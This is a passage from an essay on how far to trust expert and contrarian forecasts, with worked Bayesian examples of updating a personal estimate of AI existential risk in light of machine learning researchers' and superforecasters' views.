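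*Expert Political Judgment* (2005) found that experts did little or no better on average than someone who gave every answer an equal chance, and worse than simple rules that projected recent trends. These results support betting against the experts even less than they support the popular conclusion that experts know nothing. Events the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and events they called certain happened a little less than 75% of the time. The experts were far too confident, but the events they considered certain were still almost five times as likely to happen as those they considered impossible. Someone who bet on all the "impossible" events at even odds would have lost about 85% of the bets.

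A listener can correct for overconfidence by moving extreme forecasts closer to how often such events usually happen. In these cases that means treating "impossible" as 15% and "certain" as somewhat under 75%. Tetlock's worst forecasters were people who explained most things by one big idea, especially when they made long-range forecasts in their own specialty. Both AI communities have members like this, and a listener should move those members' extreme forecasts further than most.

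### How often dissenters turn out to be right

People who distrust a scientific consensus often mention Ignaz Semmelweis, who told doctors to wash their hands, or Alfred Wegener, who proposed that continents move. Their colleagues rejected both ideas, which were largely right. These cases prove that experts can be wrong for decades, but how much to believe the next dissenter depends on how many past dissenters were wrong.

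Suppose 1,000 scientists reject the consensus in their fields and ten of them are right. Suppose historians write about eight of those ten, but only five of the 990 who are wrong. A reader who relied on the history books would conclude that 62% of dissenters were right, when the true figure is 1%.

Nobody seems to have systematically counted how often people who bet against expert opinion were right. A count would have to start from a list that someone drew up before the outcomes were known, such as every paper in a field's main journals in 1990 that disputed an accepted view, and then check what happened to each claim. The checking would be hard for claims like those listed in *Losing Faith In Contrarianism*, which include bloggers' arguments that sleep is overrated, that medicine does little for health and that education doesn't work. Its author complains that clever people write long defences,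 others write criticisms, and readers no longer know what to think. Counting only the claims that had clearly been settled could also mislead, since a correct claim may be easier to settle than a vague one.

Medicine has a rough count of how often majority opinion was wrong. Vinay Prasad and colleagues (2013) reviewed ten years of a leading medical journal and found 363 articles that tested an established practice. In 146 (40%), the practice was no better than an older or simpler alternative, or was worse. In 138 (38%), it held up. But researchers are more likely to test a practice they already doubt, so the 40% doesn't apply to medical opinion in general. Trials revealed these errors, and a patient who had simply done the opposite of whatever doctors advised would have given up many treatments that work.

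Contrarian opinions can also attract clever people for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In *Intellectual Hipsters and Meta-Contrarianism*, Alexander gives the example of arguing that death has benefits. Anyone can see why death is bad, so pointing out its small advantages can be a way to show intelligence, though he adds that this isn't a very reliable signal. The cleverness of the people who hold such a view is also weak evidence of whether it is true.

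Applying a base rate to AI would also require deciding who the dissenters are. An alignment researcher who puts the risk at 90% and a professor who puts it at zero both disagree with most machine learning researchers, and either could cite Wegener as a dissenter who turned out to be right.

### Early warnings about COVID-19

Members of the rationalist community, which grew up around the forum LessWrong, often cite their early response to COVID-19 as evidence of their good judgement. In February 2020, several prominent members told people to prepare while many journalists and officials were still playing down the danger. One LessWrong user considered the forum's performance on COVID the most convincing evidence that it reasons well, but admitted that the people involved only partly overlapped with those who work on AI alignment.

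The warnings deserve some credit, because not every good forecaster was alarmed that February. Alexander later noted that on 20 February, superforecasters had given only a 3% chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later, which is what happened.

But the people who gave the warnings weren't betting against epidemiologists as a group. The World Health Organization had declared an international emergency on 30 January. On 24 February *The Atlantic* reported that Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, predicted that 40% to 70% of people worldwide would catch the virus within a year. The next day an official at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said that disruption to daily life might be severe. A careful reader could have reached the right conclusion by choosing which experts to believe.

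Betting against the experts would not have worked well later either. In April 2020, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues asked British experts and members of the public to forecast the pandemic's toll by the end of the year, giving ranges they were 75% sure would contain the true figures. The experts' ranges did so 44% of the time, compared with 12% for the public's. The experts were overconfident and tended to guess too low, so raising and widening their forecasts would have been right, but they were much better guides than people outside the field.

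One success also has to be weighed against false alarms. Suppose a community with good judgement would give early warning of 60% of real pandemics and 5% of outbreaks that never become pandemics, while an alarmist community would warn of 90% and 60% respectively. The COVID warning, on its own, is then slightly more likely if the community is alarmist than if it has good judgement, by 90 to 60.

The community's statements about other outbreaks matter far more. LessWrong opened in 2009, so it was running during MERS in 2012, Ebola in 2014 and Zika in 2016. If its members did not warn of a pandemic in any of these cases, their whole record would favour good judgement over alarmism by about nine to one. With a single false alarm, it would favour alarmism by about three to one. Someone could check this in the forum's archive, but nobody seems to have published the results.

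Even a good record on pandemics would mainly support the community's forecasts of AI progress, because recognising in February 2020 that COVID-19 cases were growing exponentially is similar to noticing how quickly AI is improving.

### The correct contrarian cluster

Yudkowsky's *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (2009) proposes a more careful way to learn from people who reject majority opinion. He thinks someone who holds one contrarian view is more likely than average to hold others. Some do so because they enjoy disagreeing, and others because they have investigated the question and found the majority wrong. He wants to identify the second group.

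He would ask many educated people about many disputed questions, including some whose answers he considers certain. He would then see what the people who got those right think about the open questions. The aim is to find a minority whose opinions vary with the truth, rather than to reverse the majority opinion.

Yudkowsky could think of only three suitable questions. He would look for people who are atheists, accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics (in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality), and reject the idea of philosophical zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to people but without consciousness. If such people were unusually likely to believe in cold fusion, he said he would look into it more deeply, though he didn't say he would believe in it.

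Three questions are too few to separate good judges from lucky ones. Suppose 10% of contrarians are good judges who answer each question correctly 90% of the time, and the rest guess. About 73% of the good judges will get all three right, but so will 12.5% of the others, so only 39% of those who pass will be good judges. The share could be lower because, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, the three questions have more in common with each other than with a subject like dietary science. If they all test the same habit of mind, so that people get either all of them right or all of them wrong, the share falls to 17%.

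Adding more questions would help, but he also recognised that it would make him more likely to get at least one wrong. If he has a 90% chance of being right about each question, and his errors are independent, he has a 73% chance of getting all three right and a 35% chance of getting ten out of ten. But one wrong answer in ten would do less damage than one in three, so the longer list might still be better.

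A more serious difficulty is that the person running the test decides which answers are correct. Yudkowsky regards many-worlds as certain, but he refers in the same post to physicists who mock it. One reader objected that someone who can't follow the mathematics should give more weight to a poll of physicists than to their own impression. The reply was that the test questions need true answers, not easy ones. That is correct, but it doesn't explain how anyone else can check the answers. If Yudkowsky is wrong about many-worlds, anyone using his method will select people who share his mistake and then treat their agreement as evidence. Christensen's Independence principle similarly bars people from judging others by the reasoning that is in dispute.

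Another reader pointed out that publishing the test would weaken it, because people who wanted to seem rational could learn the approved answers. Someone suggested in reply not polling LessWrong readers with those questions. Excluding them would be a serious limitation for AI risk, since many alignment researchers have read the forum for years.

It is also doubtful that being right about one subject carries over to another. Yudkowsky suggested asking a thousand economists about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and then comparing their forecasts for the economy. He knew of no such survey, and the idea depends on a correlation that nobody had measured. In the XPT, experts who had been more accurate than superforecasters about AI were less accurate about clean energy.

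Yudkowsky preferred to examine arguments directly and wanted evidence about the people making them to be "spice, not meat". The outside sign he took most seriously was a field's failure, over decades, to heed its own carefully gathered experimental evidence. He noted that he wasn't accusing AI researchers of this, so he couldn't use that sign to support his own views.

A fairer version would replace his three questions with AI forecasts whose outcomes are now known, chosen by someone neutral and with answers that don't depend on anyone's philosophy. The XPT came close to this. Accuracy there was almost unrelated to worry about existential risk, so selecting the people who had been right would hardly have changed the estimate.

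## A worked update on AI risk

No forecasting record shows how far to trust machine learning researchers on existential risk, but a reader can include doubts about their reliability in the calculation. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, then learns that the typical machine learning researcher puts the chance lower. The probabilities below are only illustrations, since nobody has measured them, and readers can replace them with their own.

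### From 20% to 16%

The reader has a credence, or degree of belief, of 50% that the researchers are an informative group, 40% that they are uninformative and 10% that they are anti-reliable. For each possibility, the reader then estimates the probability that the typical researcher would put the risk below 20%, both if a catastrophe is coming and if it isn't.

| Kind of group | Credence | Says "below 20%" if catastrophe is coming | Says "below 20%" if it isn't |
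|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Uninformative | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Anti-reliable | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Combined | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

The combined figures are averages weighted by credence:

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.56

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.74

The likelihood ratio is 0.56/0.74, or about 0.76. The reader's odds fall from 1 to 4, or 0.25, to about 0.19, a probability of 16%. A reader certain that the group was informative would have used a ratio of 0.4/0.8 and ended at 11%.

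Even an informative group could have a 0.4 chance of saying "below 20%" when a catastrophe is coming, because researchers have only today's evidence, which might make the catastrophe look unlikely.

### What would reverse the update

The researchers' opinion would raise the reader's estimate if they were more likely to say "below 20%" when catastrophe is coming (0.56) than when it isn't (0.74). The probability that an informative group says "below 20%" is 0.4 lower when catastrophe is coming, while for an anti-reliable group it is 0.2 higher. For the estimate to rise, the reader would therefore have to think the group more than twice as likely to be anti-reliable as informative. The possibility that the group is uninformative adds the same amount to both totals, so it can't affect whether the estimate rises or falls.

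If the reader kept 40% on "uninformative", they would need more than 40% on "anti-reliable" and less than 20% on "informative" to raise their estimate. Even with 50% on "anti-reliable" and 10% on "informative", the estimate would rise only to 21%. Moving in the opposite direction from the group therefore requires a lot of confidence in an unusual claim about it, and produces only a small update.

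The factor of two depends on the figures in the table. If an anti-reliable group would say "below 20%" with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, the reverse of the informative group, the reader's credence in anti-reliability would only have to exceed their credence in informativeness. If the group had only the mild slant from the earlier example about money, 0.6 and 0.5, the first credence would have to be more than four times the second.

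### If the researchers had not put it lower

The same table gives the update for the opposite observation, that the typical researcher puts the risk at 20% or more. This observation has a probability of 0.44 if catastrophe is coming and 0.26 if it isn't. The ratio is about 1.7, which raises the estimate to 30%.

Before hearing either answer, the reader should have expected "below 20%" with a probability of 0.2 × 0.56 + 0.8 × 0.74, or about 70%. The two possible estimates then average back to the starting point, as conservation of expected evidence requires:

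0.704 × 15.9% + 0.296 × 29.7% = 20%.

So the reader could predict that their estimate would probably fall. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) that people can reasonably know which way their estimate will probably move, as long as the possible changes balance when weighted by their probabilities. Here a 70% chance of falling four points roughly balances a 30% chance of rising ten.

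### Arguments the reader has already weighed

The calculation so far assumes that the researchers' opinion is entirely new information to the reader. But the reader may have studied the researchers' objections before arriving at 20%, in which case that estimate already takes part of their opinion into account.

The listener who had already read the forecaster's barometer was in the same position. Yudkowsky calls the effect "screening off" in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). If the truth affects an expert's opinion only through the arguments and evidence the expert has seen, a reader who fully understands those arguments learns nothing more from the opinion:

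P(true | argument, expert's opinion) = P(true | argument).

Readers rarely know all of an expert's arguments. Yudkowsky accepts that an expert's authority always carries some weight, because the expert is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and because judging a step in an argument may take intuitions that come only from decades of experience. Robin Hanson added in a comment that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people generally rely on authority too much when they can partly assess the arguments. Another reader replied 17 years later that many people now make the opposite mistake. Someone who has only partly checked an argument may feel well informed but miss a single flaw that can defeat it.

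Suppose the reader decides that half the weight of the researchers' opinion comes from arguments already included in the 20%. Likelihood ratios multiply, so halving the weight means taking the square root of the ratio. The square root of 0.76 is 0.87, so the estimate falls to 18% instead of 16%. If the reader had already counted everything behind the opinion, the ratio would be 1 and the estimate would stay at 20%. The half is a guess about how much the researchers know but haven't written down.

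Carlsmith had to make a similar judgement about his own work. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment published superforecasters' reviews of his report on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), he writes that they put the chance at 1%, compared with 5% in his original report. Their written arguments hadn't changed his view much. If those arguments contained all their reasons for the 1% estimate, he could have left his own estimate about where it was.

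But he lowered his confidence in his own view somewhat. He thought much of the disagreement was about how much weight to give each consideration, which is hard to argue about and may be where good forecasters have the greatest advantage. A reader who finds a group's written arguments weak should allow for the same possibility. That possibility deserves less weight if the group has barely studied the question. One participant in the XPT replied to Carlsmith that most superforecasters in that tournament hadn't engaged with the arguments in any depth.

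A single overall estimate can also hide where forecasters disagree. Carlsmith had divided the risk into six premises. The superforecasters were more worried than he was about the first three (that the relevant AI systems will be feasible, that people will have strong incentives to build them, and that aligned ones will be much harder to build). Multiplied together, their probabilities for these premises come to 42%, and his come to 21%. But they were far less worried about what would follow. For instance, they gave a 5% chance that serious failures would grow into the disempowerment of humanity, while he gave 40%. If he had adopted their figures for the first three premises and kept his own for the rest, his estimate would have doubled to about 10%. Someone who trusts a group on only part of the question should therefore update on that part, and might end up further from the group's overall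 estimate.

### What the reader expected to hear

Now take a reader who starts at 1% and thinks that people who build AI regard the danger as science fiction. This reader expects a survey to find flat dismissal, and is surprised by a median of 5%. Suppose they had thought there was a 30% chance of a median that high if catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. The ratio is 3, so their estimate rises from 1% to about 3%. Had the survey found the dismissal they expected, their estimate would have fallen to about 0.8%. For a reader like this, the survey removes a reason to feel reassured, as AI Impacts argues.

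Someone whose estimate is 1% can't expect many surprises of this kind. Carlsmith points out that they should see at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. Otherwise the average of their future estimates would be above 1%, and they should already be more worried. The reader in this example had about a 10% chance of hearing such a high median, so tripling their estimate is well within the limit.

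This reader moved towards 5% only because they had expected a lower median. A reader at 20% who learns the same median could also become more worried, even though 5% is well below their own estimate. We can show this by dividing "below 20%" into "about 5%" and "close to zero", keeping the same totals as before.

| Typical researcher's estimate | Probability if catastrophe is coming | Probability if it isn't | New estimate, starting from 20% |
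|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 0.44 | 0.26 | 30% |
| About 5% | 0.36 | 0.30 | 23% |
| Close to zero | 0.20 | 0.44 | 10% |

On these figures, a reader who hears only that the researchers' estimate is lower than their own should move to 16%. A reader who hears that it is about 5% should move to 23%, because the researchers could easily have said zero. But if the reader had thought an answer of about 5% was 20% likely if catastrophe is coming and 30% likely if it isn't, their estimate would fall to 14%. The direction of the update depends on what the reader expected the researchers to say in each case, not on whether the researchers' estimate is above or below the reader's own.

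Expectations also determine the size of the update. Carlsmith acknowledged that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, their lower numbers had to make him at least somewhat less worried. He hadn't written down a forecast of their answer, but thought he would have considered a lower number more likely. Suppose he had given a lower number an 85% chance, and would have raised his own estimate from 5% to 10% if theirs had matched or exceeded it. Their lower number should then have reduced his estimate to 4.1%. If he had given a lower number only a 60% chance, it should have reduced his estimate to 1.7%.

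### How much the assumptions matter

Each row below changes one part of the original example. Sets of three credences are in the order informative, uninformative, anti-reliable.

| Change | Ratio of "below 20%" | Estimate after "below 20%" | Estimate after "20% or more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 16% | 30% |
| Certain that the group is informative | 0.50 | 11% | 43% |
| Credences of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.86 | 18% | 25% |
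| Credences of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 | 1.00 | 20% | 20% |
| Certain that the group is anti-reliable | 1.33 | 25% | 11% |
| Informative group says it with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.52 | 11% | 41% |
| Uninformative group says it 95% of the time | 0.79 | 16% | 35% |
| Group less likely to be informative if catastrophe is coming | 0.84 | 17% | 27% |
| Half the opinion's weight already counted | 0.87 | 18% | 25% |
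| Reader starts at 5% | 0.76 | 4% | 8% |
| Reader starts at 50% | 0.76 | 43% | 63% |

A reader who hears "below 20%" ends up with an estimate between 11% and 25%, however they divide their trust among the three kinds of group. That range depends on the probabilities assigned to each kind of group, and it would be wider if the informative group's opinions tracked the truth much more closely. Moving a reader from 20% to 1% would take a likelihood ratio of about 0.04, meaning that researchers would be 25 times as likely to give the opinion if no catastrophe were coming as if one were. Such a ratio seems hard to justify for a question about the distant future.

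The uninformative group's habits make little difference to the estimate after the expected answer, but they can matter after the other answer. If such a group nearly always says "below 20%", the other answer probably came from an informative group, and the estimate after it rises to 35%.

The original example also assumes that the group is equally likely to be informative whether or not a catastrophe is coming. Some alignment researchers would deny this, because they think a field that judges danger badly is more likely to cause a disaster. The row for that case lowers the chance that the group is informative from 0.5 if no catastrophe is coming to 0.3 if one is, and adds the 0.2 difference to the chance that it is uninformative. The update is then smaller but in the same direction.

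### Mistakes that show in the arithmetic

On the figures used here, a reader with serious doubts about the group can't justify moving from 20% to 12.5%, halfway to the group's 5%. That move implies a likelihood ratio of 0.57, almost as strong as if the reader were certain that the group was informative. Many people would choose the midpoint, which can be reasonable between equals.

Another mistake is to look only at what the researchers would say if catastrophe were coming. In the example, they would probably dismiss the risk even then, with probability 0.56, but they would be more likely to dismiss it if there were no danger. The update depends on how these two probabilities compare.

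Using the disagreement twice, as the listener did with the rain forecast, can erase the update. If the reader moved 0.3 of their credence from "informative" to "anti-reliable" after hearing the opinion, and only then did the calculation, the ratio would be exactly 1. In this example, the disagreement should instead slightly increase their trust, raising their credence that the group is informative from 50% to 51%. They already thought it 80% likely that no catastrophe was coming, and in that case an informative group would usually say "below 20%".

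Treating each researcher's view as separate evidence has a much larger effect. Applying the ratio of 0.76 ten times would lower the reader's estimate from 20% to about 1.5%, and applying it once for each of ESPAI's 2,778 respondents would lower it to practically zero. The ratio already describes what the typical member of the group thinks, so the reader should apply it only once.

The reverse problem occurs when every answer makes the reader more worried. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Yudkowsky quotes an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and described their trials in 1631. The trials treated a wicked life as proof of a woman's guilt, and also a good one, because witches were thought to try to seem virtuous. Suppose our reader would go to 23% if the researchers said "below 20%" and to 30% if they didn't. Weighted by the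 probabilities of the two answers, these average 25%, so a reader who plans to respond this way should already be at 25%.

People also multiply the probability by the ratio when they should multiply the odds. For a reader who starts at 20%, the mistake makes little difference (15% instead of 16%). But for one who starts at 90%, multiplying the probability by 1.7 after an alarming answer gives about 150%, which is impossible. Multiplying the odds gives 94%.

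### Keeping two estimates

After the update, the reader has an independent estimate of 20% (the "impression" in the earlier discussion of modesty) and an all-things-considered estimate of 16%. According to *Independent impression*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory Lewis called these "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". As before, the reader uses the 16% to make decisions and tells other people the 20%.

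A reader who keeps only a single estimate may forget what evidence it already includes. If they saw the same survey again and applied the ratio to their 16%, their estimate would fall to 12.5%, and a third time would lower it to 10%, although they had learned nothing new.

New evidence usually changes both figures. If the reader learns of an experimental result that is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, they should double both odds, which raises the 20% to 33% and the 16% to 27%. But if the researchers already knew about the result when they gave their opinion, the reader also has to reconsider how much that opinion adds.

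Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, suggests in *Impression track records* that people keep separate accuracy records for their independent estimates and for the estimates they adjust in light of other people's views. Forming a good view of your own and combining other people's views well may be quite different skills. Someone deciding how much weight to give a forecaster mainly needs the record of independent estimates, because an adjusted estimate might be accurate only because of the people the forecaster listened to.

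In practice, it is hard to keep an independent estimate separate from one adjusted for other people's views. One commenter on Grace's post described thinking "20%, but I expect you to say 60%, so I'm at 40%" before the other person had said anything. Recording the 40% as an independent estimate might make the forecaster look more accurate, but it would be less useful than the 20% to anyone combining several people's views.

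The simplest precaution is to write down an independent estimate of the risk and a forecast of the survey's result before looking at the survey. With the forecast, one can tell which way the result should move the estimate, and is less likely to decide afterwards that one had expected a median of 5% all along.
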